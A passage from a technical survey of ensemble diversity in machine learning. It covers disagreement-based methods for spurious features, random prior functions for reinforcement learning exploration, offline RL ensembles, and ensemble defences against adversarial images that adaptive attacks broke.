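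In the digit and vehicle example, four rules fit the training data and differ only on the two pairings that never occur in training. The table compares each rule with an existing member that uses the digit, which therefore predicts A for a 0 with a truck and B for a 1 with a car. Disagreement is the share of unlabelled images on which the two members differ, and information is mutual information in bits. The unlabelled data contain either only the two conflicting pairings or all four pairings equally often.

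| New member's rule | 0 with truck | 1 with car | Disagreement, conflicts only | Information, conflicts only | Disagreement, all pairings | Information, all pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | A | B | 0% | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| Vehicle | B | A | 100% | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| A if either feature suggests A | A | A | 50% | 0 | 25% | 0.31 |
| A only if both features suggest A | B | B | 50% | 0 | 25% | 0.31 |

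When the features always conflict, the vehicle rule disagrees the most with the digit rule, so D-BAT favours it. Pagliardini and colleagues prove this for two binary features. Mutual information cannot distinguish the vehicle rule from a copy of the digit rule on these data, because the digit rule's output can be worked out exactly from either its opposite or its copy.

When all pairings are equally common, the vehicle rule is the only one with zero mutual information, so DivDis favours it. D-BAT has difficulty because half the unlabelled images now look like the training data, and it penalises the members for agreeing on those too.

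### Finding the rule and choosing it

The table shows D-BAT's accuracy on three planted problems. It lists the easy feature before the harder one, which determines the test labels. In the "other objects" rows, the unlabelled images contain categories that appear in neither the training nor the test data.

| Planted features | Unlabelled images | Ordinary network (%) | D-BAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
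| Colour, digit shape | Like the test images | 12.3 | 90.2 |
| Colour, digit shape | Other objects | 27.1 | 90.1 |
| Digit, clothing | Like the test images | 52.9 | 94.8 |
| Digit, clothing | Other objects | 52.9 | 89.0 |
| Digit, vehicle | Like the test images | 50.0 | 73.3 |
| Digit, vehicle | Other objects | 50.0 | 58.0 |

D-BAT clearly found the second rule in most cases, but it did much worse on vehicles when the unlabelled photographs showed things such as frogs and cats. A shortcut that Pagliardini and colleagues warn about may have contributed. If a network can easily distinguish unlabelled images from training images, it can disagree on the unlabelled ones without learning a new way to classify the training ones.

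Each D-BAT score is for the better of two members, which the researchers picked by accuracy on labelled validation images. The easy feature was random in those images, so accuracy on them showed which member had the right rule. Without such labels, a user could only average the members' predictions. If one member follows the digit and the other the vehicle, the average is close to 50% whenever the two conflict, which is a useful warning but doesn't give the correct answer.

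Lee and colleagues separately measured how well methods find the right explanation and how well they choose it, using pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In training, waterbirds appeared only on water and landbirds only on land. The score is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. All the methods in the table used two ensemble members.

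| Method | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 33.4 |
| Ordinary ensemble, better member chosen with labels | 36.0 |
| DivDis, better head chosen with labels | 82.4 |

Choosing the better member improved the ordinary ensemble by only 1.2 points, presumably because both members had learned the background. DivDis, with its better member chosen the same way, added another 46.4 points. Nearly all of the improvement therefore depended on training a member that used a different rule, although someone still had to identify that member.

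Choosing needed few labels. DivDis asked for labels on the 16 images where its heads disagreed most. In the digit and vehicle test, one such label was enough, while randomly selected images required up to 32. Lee and colleagues also derive a number of random labels that is always sufficient. With N heads, a lead of Δ for the best one and a permitted failure probability of δ, it is

2(ln 2N − ln δ)/Δ²

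For a lead of 30 percentage points and a failure probability of 5%, the formula gives 98 labels for two heads and 149 for twenty. It is conservative, but the number of labels it requires grows slowly with the number of heads.

DivDis with 4 labels also did better than two methods that trained on 128 labelled images from the target data, so the labels alone don't explain its success. But it also had the advantage of unlabelled images of both kinds of bird on both backgrounds, which the other two methods did not use.

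The four-block collages test whether the methods can find more than two rules. For each block, the table shows the accuracy of the best member when only that block carries the label.

| Method | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Clothing | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained with only that block informative | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |
| Input-gradient penalty, 8 networks | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 |
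| Input-gradient penalty, 16 networks | 96.6 | 72.1 | 64.6 | 58.4 |
| Input-gradient penalty, 16 sharing lower layers | 99.7 | 50.8 | 50.3 | 50.2 |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4 | 75.1 | 66.1 | 53.4 |

Four DivDis heads roughly matched 16 separate networks trained with the gradient penalty, although neither method learned much about the photographs. When Lee and colleagues doubled the width and height of the images, the gradient penalty found only the digits, while DivDis scored about the same. The comparison isn't quite fair, because only DivDis trained on unlabelled collages in which the four blocks varied independently.

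DivDis also failed on one of four planted problems that used photographs of celebrities. In that problem, the label was wavy hair and the competing feature was high cheekbones. Its worst-group accuracy was 67.1%, compared with 71.9% for ordinary training and 83.7% for a method that trains for the worst group.

### Sensitivity to the unlabelled data and the network

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied the share of unlabelled images on which the easy feature gives the correct answer. They first analysed a problem with two numerical inputs and straight decision boundaries. When the share is 0, D-BAT recovers the correct rule, while DivDis produces a boundary halfway between the two rules. When the share is one half, DivDis recovers the correct rule, while D-BAT's new member reverses every prediction of the existing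 one and so contradicts even the training labels.

Experiments with digits and vehicles followed the same pattern. Each method worked best at its own share and lost up to 30 percentage points at other shares. Both methods fell to chance as the share approached 1. Neither stronger diversity weights nor more members made up for unsuitable unlabelled data.

This largely resolves a dispute over the two methods. Pagliardini and colleagues call mutual information the wrong measure of diversity, and show that it selects the wrong classifier in a small example. But the two features always conflicted in their unlabelled data, which is the case that suits D-BAT. The choice of loss should depend on how often the features conflict in the unlabelled data, and a user who doesn't know the second feature can't measure that.

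The choice of network matters about as much. On the bird pictures and on Office-Home, which has images of everyday objects in several visual styles, switching from the best combination of architecture and pretraining to the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. No network was best on both datasets, and accuracy on ImageNet did not reliably predict which would work. Adding members did not help D-BAT with the second-best network on the bird pictures, where its worst-group accuracy was 57.1% at every ensemble size from two to five. All these scores assume that someone always picks the best member, so the differences come from finding the rule, not from choosing it.

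In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues planted two misleading rules, one that a simple fully connected network tends to learn and one that ResNet-18 tends to learn. They kept the training data fixed and changed only which misleading rule always conflicted with the correct one in the unlabelled data. When the simple network's rule always conflicted, D-BAT scored 89.2% with the simple network and 56.7% with ResNet-18. When ResNet-18's rule did, D-BAT scored 55.4% with the simple network and 77.0% with ResNet-18.

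Benoit and colleagues also prove that diversity alone does not guarantee a good member. For n unlabelled inputs and two classes, there can be 2n − 1 members that fit the training data, any two of which agree on at most half of the inputs, and none of which does better than chance. The earlier table of rules contains an example with n = 2. Without the vehicle rule, any two of the remaining three rules agree on at most one of the two conflicting pairings. Against the vehicle labels, the digit rule gets both pairings wrong and the other two rules get one right each. A good second member is therefore likely only if the network already tends to learn the kind of rule that is correct.

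### Data without a planted rule

Planted tests favour these methods because the experimenter, unlike most users, knows which second rule to look for and can supply unlabelled inputs that expose it. If the unlabelled photographs, like the labelled ones, all showed cows on grass and camels on sand, disagreement could not separate the animals from the backgrounds.

An experiment on chest X-rays is closer to practice. Many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain in place, so a network can learn to recognise the drain instead of the disease. On patients without a drain, DivDis raised the AUROC for detecting the disease from 0.717 to 0.737. This modest gain still relied on knowing about the drains in advance, because Lee and colleagues selected the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed one.

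D-BAT's results on other natural data vary. For Office-Home, Pagliardini and colleagues trained on product photographs and clip art, used artworks as the unlabelled data and tested on ordinary photographs. A single D-BAT member scored 51.7%, the same as an ordinary network. On tumour images from a new hospital, D-BAT raised accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1% when the unlabelled images came from that hospital and to 88.8% when they came from a different one.

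The tumour result is impressive, but it is unclear whether disagreement caused it. The best diversity weight α was only 0.000001, so small that the penalty hardly affects training directly. Processing the extra images might have helped in another way, such as by changing the averages that many networks use to normalise their signals. Training with the same images and a weight of zero would test this.

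Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, extended D-BAT's penalty to ImageNet without any separate unlabelled data. Their method rewards disagreement on hard training images, which it identifies during training. Each image gets the weight

ensemble's loss on the image / (average loss in the batch)²

so hard images count more, and the penalty as a whole grows as the ensemble improves. An image with twice the average loss has a weight of 1 when the average is 2, and a weight of 4 when the average has fallen to 0.5. To save computation, the method compares one random pair of members per batch and trains only the last two layers of a pretrained network.

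On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the ImageNet classes, a single network scored 44.7%. Averaging five diversified members raised the score to 48.7%, and averaging fifty raised it to 53.8%. But when Rubinstein and colleagues picked the best single member for each test set, their method was only about as good as the strongest ordinary ensembles. The gain seems to come mostly from averaging rather than from one member that learned a better rule.

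The paper proposes detecting unfamiliar images with a score that takes the highest probability any member gives to each class and adds these up over the classes. When every member is certain, the score equals the number of different answers they give. With this score, diversified ensembles detected nature photographs of unfamiliar categories with an AUROC of 0.977, compared with 0.969 for the best ordinary ensemble, but their accuracy on ImageNet was 82.9% instead of 85.5%. Ensembles trained with D-BAT's original penalty, using ImageNet-R as unlabelled data, reached an AUROC of 0.971 and an accuracy of 85.2%.

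The ensemble that best detected slightly corrupted images had an AUROC of 0.681, compared with 0.643 for the best ordinary ensemble. However, the five members of the higher-scoring ensemble gave five different answers to almost every image, including ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the ensemble's accuracy was 1%. Members that disagree this much no longer fit the labelled data, so they cannot represent five explanations of it.

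## Random priors tested in prediction and reinforcement learning

Tests with planted rules show whether ensemble members can learn different explanations of the same data, but not whether they disagree by the right amount. Checking this requires a task where the experimenter knows the correct uncertainty, for example because the true function was drawn at random from a known distribution. Such tests are especially important for random prior functions, the fixed random networks added to each member, because the proof that they work covers only linear models.

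### Predictions for several inputs at once

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark of this kind, *The Neural Testbed*. It generates data with random neural networks and scores a method's predictions for single inputs and for several inputs jointly. Some popular Bayesian methods predicted single labels well but sets of labels badly, and performance in decision tasks depended on the quality of the joint predictions.

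The joint score can distinguish ensembles that score equally on single predictions. For example, ten unfamiliar inputs may resemble one another, with nothing in the data to show whether they belong to class A or class B. In one ensemble, half the members give A a probability of 0.9 on all ten inputs and the other half give it 0.1. In another, every member gives 0.5. Both ensembles average 0.5 on each input, so their scores on single predictions are equal. But if all ten inputs turn out to be A, the first ensemble gave that outcome a probability of (0.9¹⁰ + 0.1¹⁰)/2, or about 0.17, and the second gave it about 0.001. Once one input is known to be A, the first ensemble can also give more weight to the members that favoured A, which raises the probability of A for the next input to 0.82, while in the second ensemble it stays at 0.5.

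In *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) found that prior functions significantly improved joint predictions. Bootstrapping helped further when the signal-to-noise ratio varied between inputs.

The linear model from earlier may explain this. With a prior variance of 1, if members fit the exact targets instead of perturbed copies, the variance across them is the square of the correct variance. After one observation, that is half the correct value when the noise variance is 1, but only an eleventh when the noise variance is 0.1. A wider prior could correct one of these errors but not both.

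### Random networks that are too simple

A trainable network can cancel a prior function everywhere if that function is simple enough, and ordinary random networks often are. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) drew a curve from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose exact posterior is easy to compute, and sampled it in three tight clusters of 50 points. Both a bootstrapped ensemble and an ensemble with small random ReLU networks as priors became confident in the gaps between clusters, where their predictions were wrong. The random networks were almost straight lines over this range, so fitting them at the clusters also determined their values in between.

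Their replacement is a sum of m random cosine waves:

g(x) = √(2/m) × Σ cos(ωᵢ·x + bᵢ)

The shifts bᵢ are uniformly random, and the frequencies ωᵢ come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/ℓ. The correlation between the values of g at two inputs a distance d apart is then exp(−d²/2ℓ²), so the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the function varies. With ℓ = 1, the correlation is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. With these priors, uncertainty grew with distance from the clusters.

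Diaz-Bone and colleagues also used eight standard regression datasets, such as concrete strength and wine quality. They sorted each dataset by one input variable and held out the middle third as unfamiliar data. In the table, the AUROC measures how well uncertainty separates familiar points from badly predicted unfamiliar ones. The correlation is between uncertainty and error size. All ensembles have ten members.

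| Prior | AUROC, eight datasets | Correlation with error, eight datasets | AUROC, artificial curve | Correlation with error, artificial curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, bootstrapped data | 0.734 | 0.304 | 0.931 | 0.410 |
| Random ReLU network | 0.749 | 0.177 | 0.995 | 0.393 |
| Cosine waves, ℓ = 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 | 0.997 | 0.596 |
| Cosine waves, ℓ = 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 | 0.997 | 0.681 |

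On the artificial curve, ReLU priors separated points in the gaps from points at the data almost as well as cosine waves did. Their uncertainty was usually higher in the gaps than at the data, but their main weakness was that it was still too small there, which reduced its correlation with error.

On the eight datasets, the bootstrapped ensemble had the highest correlation with error, probably because its members trained on the labels. The other three rows get their uncertainty from networks that only learned to cancel g at the training inputs, as in the fitted prior networks of Ciosek and colleagues. That uncertainty can respond to where the data lie, but not to how noisy the labels are. (The errors on real data are approximate, because a network trained on the full dataset stood in for the unknown true function.)

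### Why exploration needs disagreement

In reinforcement learning, ensemble members usually predict action values. An action's value is the total future reward the agent can expect after taking it in a given state, with later rewards discounted. An agent that always takes the action with the highest predicted value never tests the actions it underrates. Occasional random actions help only when a short sequence of actions leads to the reward. If a reward requires 20 correct choices in a row between two actions, an agent choosing at random will find it about once in a million attempts.

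Bootstrapped DQN, an ensemble version of the deep Q-network algorithm, explores by picking one member at random at the start of each episode and taking the actions that member predicts are best until the episode ends. The choice of member matters only where members disagree, and there the agent tries out different predictions from one episode to the next. Because the agent follows the same member for the whole episode, it can carry out a long plan to reach a state to which only that member assigns a high value.

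When ensemble members disagree about the value of a distant state, they also need to disagree about the states that lead to it. Suppose a step without reward leads from state 1 to state 2, and two members value state 2 at 2 and 4. If each member trains on its own prediction, without discounting, they will value state 1 at 2 and 4 as well. If both train on the average, they will value state 1 at 3, which no longer reflects their uncertainty about state 2. Osband and colleagues prove that a loss common in variational methods, another family of Bayesian approximations, also leaves no uncertainty in the value of the earlier state.

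### A chain, a pole and a video game

Osband and colleagues tested random priors on a task that random exploration fails to solve. The agent starts at the top left of an N × N grid and falls one row at each step. One of its two actions moves it left and the other moves it right, but the assignment varies from cell to cell. Each move right incurs a penalty of 0.01/N, and the only positive reward is 1, at the far right. Moving right at every step earns 0.99 in total, while every other sequence earns zero or less. An agent that learns only from its early experience therefore learns to stop moving right.

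The experiments covered chains of length 5 to 60, with 20 members per ensemble, five random seeds and at most 500,000 episodes. All the ensembles did much better than an agent that explored by taking occasional random actions, but only the ensemble with additive prior functions solved the long chains. Its learning time grew roughly as N³, where N is the chain length, so doubling the length would multiply the number of episodes by about eight. Random exploration needs on the order of 2ᴺ episodes, which is about 10¹⁸ for N = 60.

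Pulling each member's weights towards its random initial values barely helped at any strength. Dropout also failed on long chains, even after tuning. A bonus for rarely visited states did much worse than the prior functions, even when it was calculated from the true visit counts. Larger ensembles solved longer chains, but the benefit levelled off fairly early.

The prior functions work here even if no member starts with the right sequence. When the agent reaches a new row, some member probably overestimates the value of an unvisited state by enough to outweigh the small penalty for going there. Once the agent follows that member's predictions, it visits the state, and the result corrects the member's estimate.

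The chain is a favourable test for random priors partly because each cell has its own input to the network. Fitting the prior function at visited cells therefore reveals little about its values at other cells. Diaz-Bone and colleagues later gave this encoding as the reason almost any random prior works on such a grid.

The next task, swinging up a pole on a cart, has continuous inputs. The pole starts out hanging down. The agent is penalized for moving the cart and earns a reward only while the pole is upright, nearly still and centred. Osband and colleagues compared the ensemble with priors against the same ensemble without them, a standard deep Q-network and D4PG, a leading control algorithm at the time. Only the ensemble with priors earned a positive reward. When its prior scale was too small, the agent kept still, which earns zero reward.

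The hardest test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. The agent saw only the screen, and the ensemble members shared their image-processing layers to save computation. The prior functions again changed the agent's behaviour and appeared critical to exploration. But each result averages only three seeds, so this evidence is much weaker than the evidence from the chain.

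### Priors trained to differ

Two members can start with similar random functions by chance, especially in a small ensemble. To prevent this, Weng and Li (2023), in *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train the prior functions to differ before the agent takes its first step, then freeze them. The training rewards action preferences that differ from the ensemble's median and strongly curved outputs, and it penalises large values. In a one-dimensional example, the untrained random priors were again nearly straight lines, while the trained ones were curved and spread out.

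In the main test, an agent must find a hidden sequence of N binary choices. A wrong choice ends the episode with no reward, and only the complete sequence earns a reward of 1. Within 5,000 episodes, a deep Q-network with occasional random actions solved sequences of length 8, and choosing purely at random solved length 11. An ensemble of ten members with trained priors solved length 17, which has 131,072 possible sequences. Ordinary random priors did about as well as no priors.

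That last result seems to conflict with the chain experiment, but the set-ups differed. Weng and Li switched to a new random member at every step, so their agent lost the advantage of following one member's plan for a whole episode. They also don't mention scaling the random priors, whereas Osband and colleagues searched for the best scale on the chain and used 10.

On three classic control problems, ensembles of five networks with trained priors learned fastest. On two of them, Acrobot and Mountain Car, ensembles with trained, random and no priors ended at similar rewards, as expected, since a prior's influence should fade as data arrive. In Mountain Car, the trained priors led the agent to explore on about 40% of its early actions, compared with 30% for random priors.

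The size of the gain is uncertain. The curves average five runs, and the shaded bands extend only 0.3 standard deviations to each side, which is less than one standard error. Weng and Li also don't test separately whether the agent benefits from members that differ more or from functions that curve more. Curvature is a plausible explanation, since the cosine priors helped through curvature alone.

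### When the prior leaks into the learning target

Prior functions cause another problem when a network learns from its own predictions. A member's value is the sum of a trained part f and a prior function g, and its target is the reward r plus the discounted value of the next step. Both the current value and the next value contain g. Diaz-Bone and colleagues collect these terms and show that f is in effect learning from an apparent reward of

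r + γ × g(next step) − g(current step)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the reward is 0, γ is 0.99, and the prior function is 0.5 now and −0.3 at the next step. The apparent reward is then −0.297 − 0.5 = −0.797, although the agent received nothing. A member with the opposite prior values would learn from +0.797.

The extra terms would do no harm if f learned perfectly. Over a long path, the discounted terms cancel, leaving only −g at the first step, which is exactly what f must learn to offset the prior there. In practice, f has to learn this correction from a long series of random amounts, and its errors feed back into its later targets. Diaz-Bone and colleagues argue that the prior therefore acts as noise in the reward.

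Their repair divides f into three networks with separate losses:

- A base network learns the ordinary value from the real rewards alone.
- A corrector c learns to output −g for the states and actions in the data, so c + g is near zero there and stays large elsewhere.
- A third network learns the discounted sum of the remainders c + g that the agent would meet in the future.

The original squared error is at most three times the sum of these losses. If the networks are flexible enough, the exact solution of the separated problem also solves the original one. Separating the losses prevents one network from offsetting another's errors.

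To test the change, they froze a partly trained policy and learned only its value function, with three seeds per setting. On the cartpole task, uncertainty estimates from the separate losses identified rarely visited states and tracked errors better, whatever the prior's length scale. On a simulated running cheetah, this held only for length scales of 2.5 and above. Both training methods still predicted values poorly in parts of the rarely visited regions.

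The full algorithm, DEVOTE, makes two further changes. First, it sums the absolute size of the remainders, because a remainder of +0.4 followed by one of −0.4 would otherwise nearly cancel. The agent uses this sum as a bonus for reachable novelty instead of acting on one random value function per episode. Second, DEVOTE moves the weights of the exploring policy and of the third network halfway towards new random values every 250,000 steps. Without such resets, an agent in a U-shaped maze stopped exploring with one arm still unvisited, and a growing share of its units became inactive. Moderate resets nearly eliminated the inactive units, but the agent still explored too little, so inactive units cannot fully explain the lack of exploration.

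The table gives the benchmark results, averaged over five seeds. The random-prior ensemble follows Osband and colleagues' method, with ReLU priors. The first three tasks have no reward, and the score is the share of possible states the agent visits.

| Task | Steps (millions) | Length scale chosen for DEVOTE | Random-prior ensemble | DEVOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 grid | 0.5 | 1 | Little benefit | Level with the best |
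| Spiral maze | 5 | 1 | Good coverage | Best coverage |
| Running cheetah | 5 | 7.5 | Little benefit | Best coverage |
| Ant in a maze | 40 | 7.5 | Goal not reached | Highest return |
| Robot arm moving a cube | 40 | 1 | Lower return | Highest return |

The older method's poor results on the grid do not necessarily contradict its success on the chain. Half a million steps is only 10,000 episodes on this grid, while Osband and colleagues allowed up to 500,000.

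Diaz-Bone and colleagues also removed DEVOTE's components one at a time. The separate losses helped on all three reward-free tasks. Resets mattered most in the spiral maze, where the unexplored region keeps moving. The cosine prior and the separate losses mattered most for the cheetah, but the cosine prior made little difference on the grid.

The comparison somewhat favours DEVOTE, because its length scale was the best of four in a preliminary search on each task, and the paper describes no similar search for the other methods' priors. The length scale had a large effect in both the maze and the cheetah task, but in opposite directions. A rapidly varying prior keeps uncertainty high in unvisited places, but with the cheetah's 17 inputs it is also hard to cancel in visited ones. Someone facing a new task would therefore not know which length scale to use.

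### A prior on the data

All of these methods add a function to the network. Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, proposes placing the prior on the data instead. The method gives each real observation a random weight, adds invented observations drawn from a distribution the user specifies, and trains an ordinary network on the mixture. Repeating this with new weights and new invented data gives another sample of the value function. The agent follows one sample for a whole episode, so it can explore with a single network instead of an ensemble.

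The method uses a Dirichlet process, which is a distribution over distributions. Under the standard formula, the invented data have an average share of α/(α + n) after n real observations, where α sets the strength of the prior. With α = 10, the share is 50% after 10 observations and 1% after 990. (The paper's sampling procedure gives a slightly larger share, (α + 1)/(α + 1 + n), which doesn't match the posterior it states.) Even at 1%, the invented observations can determine the predictions where there are no real ones.

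Vashishtha reports solving grids of up to 50 × 50, with the required experience growing as N^1.45. At that rate, doubling N would multiply the learning time by 2.7, compared with 8 under cubic growth. The two rates are hard to compare because invented observations can include a user's guesses about rewards and how the environment works, while a random network contains no such information. Some of the advantage may therefore come from a better-informed prior.

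### Members that learn from one another's data

A drawback of exploring with an ensemble is that each member generates only a fraction of its own training data. The members take turns acting but train on a shared store of experience, so in an ensemble of ten, that fraction is a tenth. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (Lin, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) compared such members with a single agent that had the same amount of data and the same network size. The tests covered 55 Atari games with five seeds each and four simulated robots with 30 seeds each.

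The ensemble's individual members did worse than the single agent in most of the games and on three of the four robots. Combining the members at test time, by majority vote in the games and by averaging their actions on the robots, often made up the difference. Earlier work often reported only the combined result, which is probably why it missed the problem. In most of the games where the voting ensemble beat the single agent, its members individually did worse, so most of the benefit there came from voting rather than better exploration.

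To find the cause, Lin and colleagues trained agents in pairs. One agent generated 90% of the data and the other 10%, and both trained on exactly the same batches. The second agent learned much less than the first, and the gap was about as large as the one between a single agent and an ensemble member. Games with a large gap in one comparison also tended to have a large gap in the other. An ensemble member apparently learns poorly because most of its data come from other policies, so it rarely gets to test its own mistaken predictions.

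The variety of the data was probably not the problem. Ensemble members did better than the second agent of each pair, even though they learn from nine other policies instead of one, which should be harder. Lin and colleagues suggest that the wider range of experience helped the ensemble members.

Several obvious remedies failed or had drawbacks. A larger store of experience helped on two robots but did not consistently help in the games. Drawing at least half of each member's training data from its own episodes made no difference. Smaller ensembles and shared layers improved the individual members, but the members agreed more and voting helped less.

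The remedy that worked kept the networks separate and gave each one extra outputs that predict the other members' values. These outputs serve only to make the network learn features that suit several policies, and are not used to choose actions. They add at most 5% to the parameters of the Atari network. On the simulated humanoid, members had scored about 3,000 points below a single agent, and the extra outputs cut that gap to about 500. The combined policies also improved and gave the best results on both the games and the robots.

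These ensembles had no random prior functions, so the results do not show that priors cause the problem. However, any method in which members take turns and share data can have the same problem, and stronger disagreement should make it worse. On the chain, the harm is small compared with the benefit of finding the reward at all. It matters more in games where a single agent already finds plenty of rewards. DEVOTE could have a similar problem because its reward-seeking policy never collects data itself. Its exploring policy is meant to become more like the reward-seeking policy as uncertainty shrinks, which should reduce the mismatch late in training.

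### Learning from fixed data

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. If it overrates an action missing from that data, it cannot correct the mistake by trying the action. Disagreement within the ensemble is therefore a reason to avoid an action, the opposite of its role in exploration.

One way to build in this caution is to use the lowest value that any member predicts. Suppose the members' predictions for an unfamiliar action are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. On average, the lowest of two predictions is 0.56s below the mean, the lowest of 50 is 2.25s below it, and the lowest of 500 is 3.04s below it. Going from 50 to 500 members therefore lowers the value used by 0.79s on average, while doubling the spread of 50 members' predictions lowers it by 2.25s.

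An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, found that adding members worked surprisingly well but could take a very large number. They then increased the spread by penalizing members whose values change in the same direction when the action changes. This penalty resembles the input-gradient penalty of Teney and colleagues, but it applies only to the action and is meant to make members disagree about unrecorded actions rather than to find a second rule. It cut the number of networks needed to as little as a tenth.

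In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) object to another common choice in such ensembles, training all members on the same cautious target. In the earlier example, two members valued state 2 at 2 and 4. If the lowest value were their shared target, both would learn a value of 2 for state 1, and their disagreement would not carry over. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that shared cautious targets can even produce estimates that are too optimistic. This can happen because networks generalise, so lowering the target at one input can raise the output at another.

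Their own method gives each member a separate network and its own targets, and applies caution only when choosing actions. It beat well-tuned alternatives by a wide margin on difficult maze tasks. Ensembles whose members share weights performed worse, which is consistent with the audits that found little disagreement among BatchEnsemble members.

Ensemble members disagree for different reasons in these two methods. In An and colleagues' method, the members share a target, so a penalty has to make their slopes differ. In Ghasemipour and colleagues' method, the members start from different weights and each builds on its own earlier predictions, so their differences can accumulate over many steps. Neither method adds a random prior function. The curse of diversity does not arise in either, because the members do not collect data.

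Later work found ways to get similar caution with less computation. *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2022) reduced the number of members by training on larger batches with an adjusted learning rate. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Nikulin and colleagues, 2023) replaced the ensemble with a measure of how badly a trained network copies a fixed random one, the principle behind fitted prior networks. Earlier attempts to use this copying error offline had failed, but it performed about as well as the ensembles once Nikulin and colleagues changed how the action enters the random network. This is further evidence that the form of a random prior matters as much as its presence.

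## Diversity as a defence against adversarial inputs

Changes to an image that are too slight for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify it. Other networks often misclassify the altered image, called an adversarial example, even if they have a different design. An attacker who cannot inspect a classifier can therefore prepare adversarial examples on a substitute network to use against it.

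An ensemble might offer some protection if its members had different weaknesses, because an alteration that fooled one would leave the others correct, and the average might still be right. Independent training does not produce such members. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) altered CIFAR-10 photographs to fool one set of ordinary networks, then showed them to another ensemble of three, whose accuracy fell from 93.9% to 0%. A common explanation, from Ilyas and colleagues (2019), is that networks rely on patterns that predict the label well, even though people don't notice them and small changes can erase them. Networks trained separately on the same data tend to learn similar patterns.

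Researchers test such defences in two ways. In a transfer test, they alter images to fool substitute networks, then try those images on the ensemble. In a white-box test, they have full access to the ensemble and alter images to fool it. The size of an alteration, ε, is the largest change to any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.03 is a change of about 8 on the usual 0–255 brightness scale.

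### Different wrong answers

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, proposed adaptive diversity promoting, or ADP. Unlike the general output penalties described earlier, it makes members differ only in the probabilities they give to wrong classes. For each training image, the members together minimise

sum of the members' cross-entropy losses − α × entropy of the averaged prediction − λ × log D

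where α and λ are weights and D is a determinant. To calculate D, remove the correct class from each member's prediction, scale the remaining probabilities to a vector of length 1, and put the dot products between all pairs of these vectors in a matrix. The determinant of that matrix is the squared volume that the vectors span.

For two members, the matrix has ones on its diagonal and the dot product c elsewhere, so D = 1 − c². Suppose an image shows a dog, the only wrong classes are cat and truck, and both members give "dog" a probability of 0.7.

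| First member: cat, truck | Second member: cat, truck | c | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 0.3, 0 | 0, 0.3 | 0 | 1 |

−log D is infinite in the first row, so the loss rules out identical members, and zero in the last. The members give "dog" the same probability in all three rows, so D does not encourage disagreement about the correct class. Pang and colleagues chose this design because accurate networks lose too much accuracy when training makes their errors differ. Abe and colleagues later made a similar argument about the ceiling.

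Because of the scaling, D also doesn't depend on the total probability given to the wrong classes, so members could assign them almost none and still reach D = 1. Pang and colleagues prove that without the entropy term the best solution is complete certainty, as in ordinary training. The entropy term keeps some probability on the wrong classes. With three members, ten classes and α = 2, their formula gives the correct class a probability of about 0.59, and each member divides the other 0.41 among three wrong classes that no other member uses.

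On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, ADP raised the members' error rates from about 8.5% to between 9.3% and 9.9%, while the ensemble's error fell from 6.78% to 6.56%. The claimed gain in robustness was much larger. In a white-box test at ε = 0.01, the ADP ensemble classified 48.4% of altered images correctly, compared with 23.4% for an ordinary ensemble. At ε = 0.02, the figures were 30.4% and 6.6%.

### What stronger tests found

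In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen published defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They ran their white-box tests of ADP on the trained networks that Pang and colleagues had released. At ε = 0.01, accuracy fell from the reported 48.4% to 0%.

The original tests stopped too early. Each one searches for a harmful alteration to an image, and if the search ends before it converges, it can miss one that exists, so the image is wrongly counted as safe. A better-tuned search of the same kind, run to convergence, alone lowered accuracy to 10%. The original evaluation was also less thorough than it looked, because three of its main tests were so similar that if one missed an alteration, the others probably would too. A substantially different test found most of the remaining failures.

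Tramèr and colleagues had been suspicious because ADP appeared to beat adversarial training, the standard defence, which trains a network on correctly labelled images that have been altered to fool it. They compare ADP's 30.4% at ε = 0.02 with 27.8% for adversarial training. The two figures come from different tests, but ADP was also ahead in three of the four tests that Pang and colleagues ran on both defences. Pang and colleagues also reported that combining the two worked better than adversarial training alone, but that result is unreliable too because it came from the same kind of unconverged tests.

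Two other ensemble defences failed in the same study. One trained its members on different yes-or-no tasks and combined their answers with an error-correcting code. Its accuracy at ε = 0.031 was under 5%, not the reported 57%. The other combined networks of different numerical precision, and its accuracy fell to 1.5%. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that a claim of robustness needs a strong test designed for the particular defence, not that these techniques have no merit.

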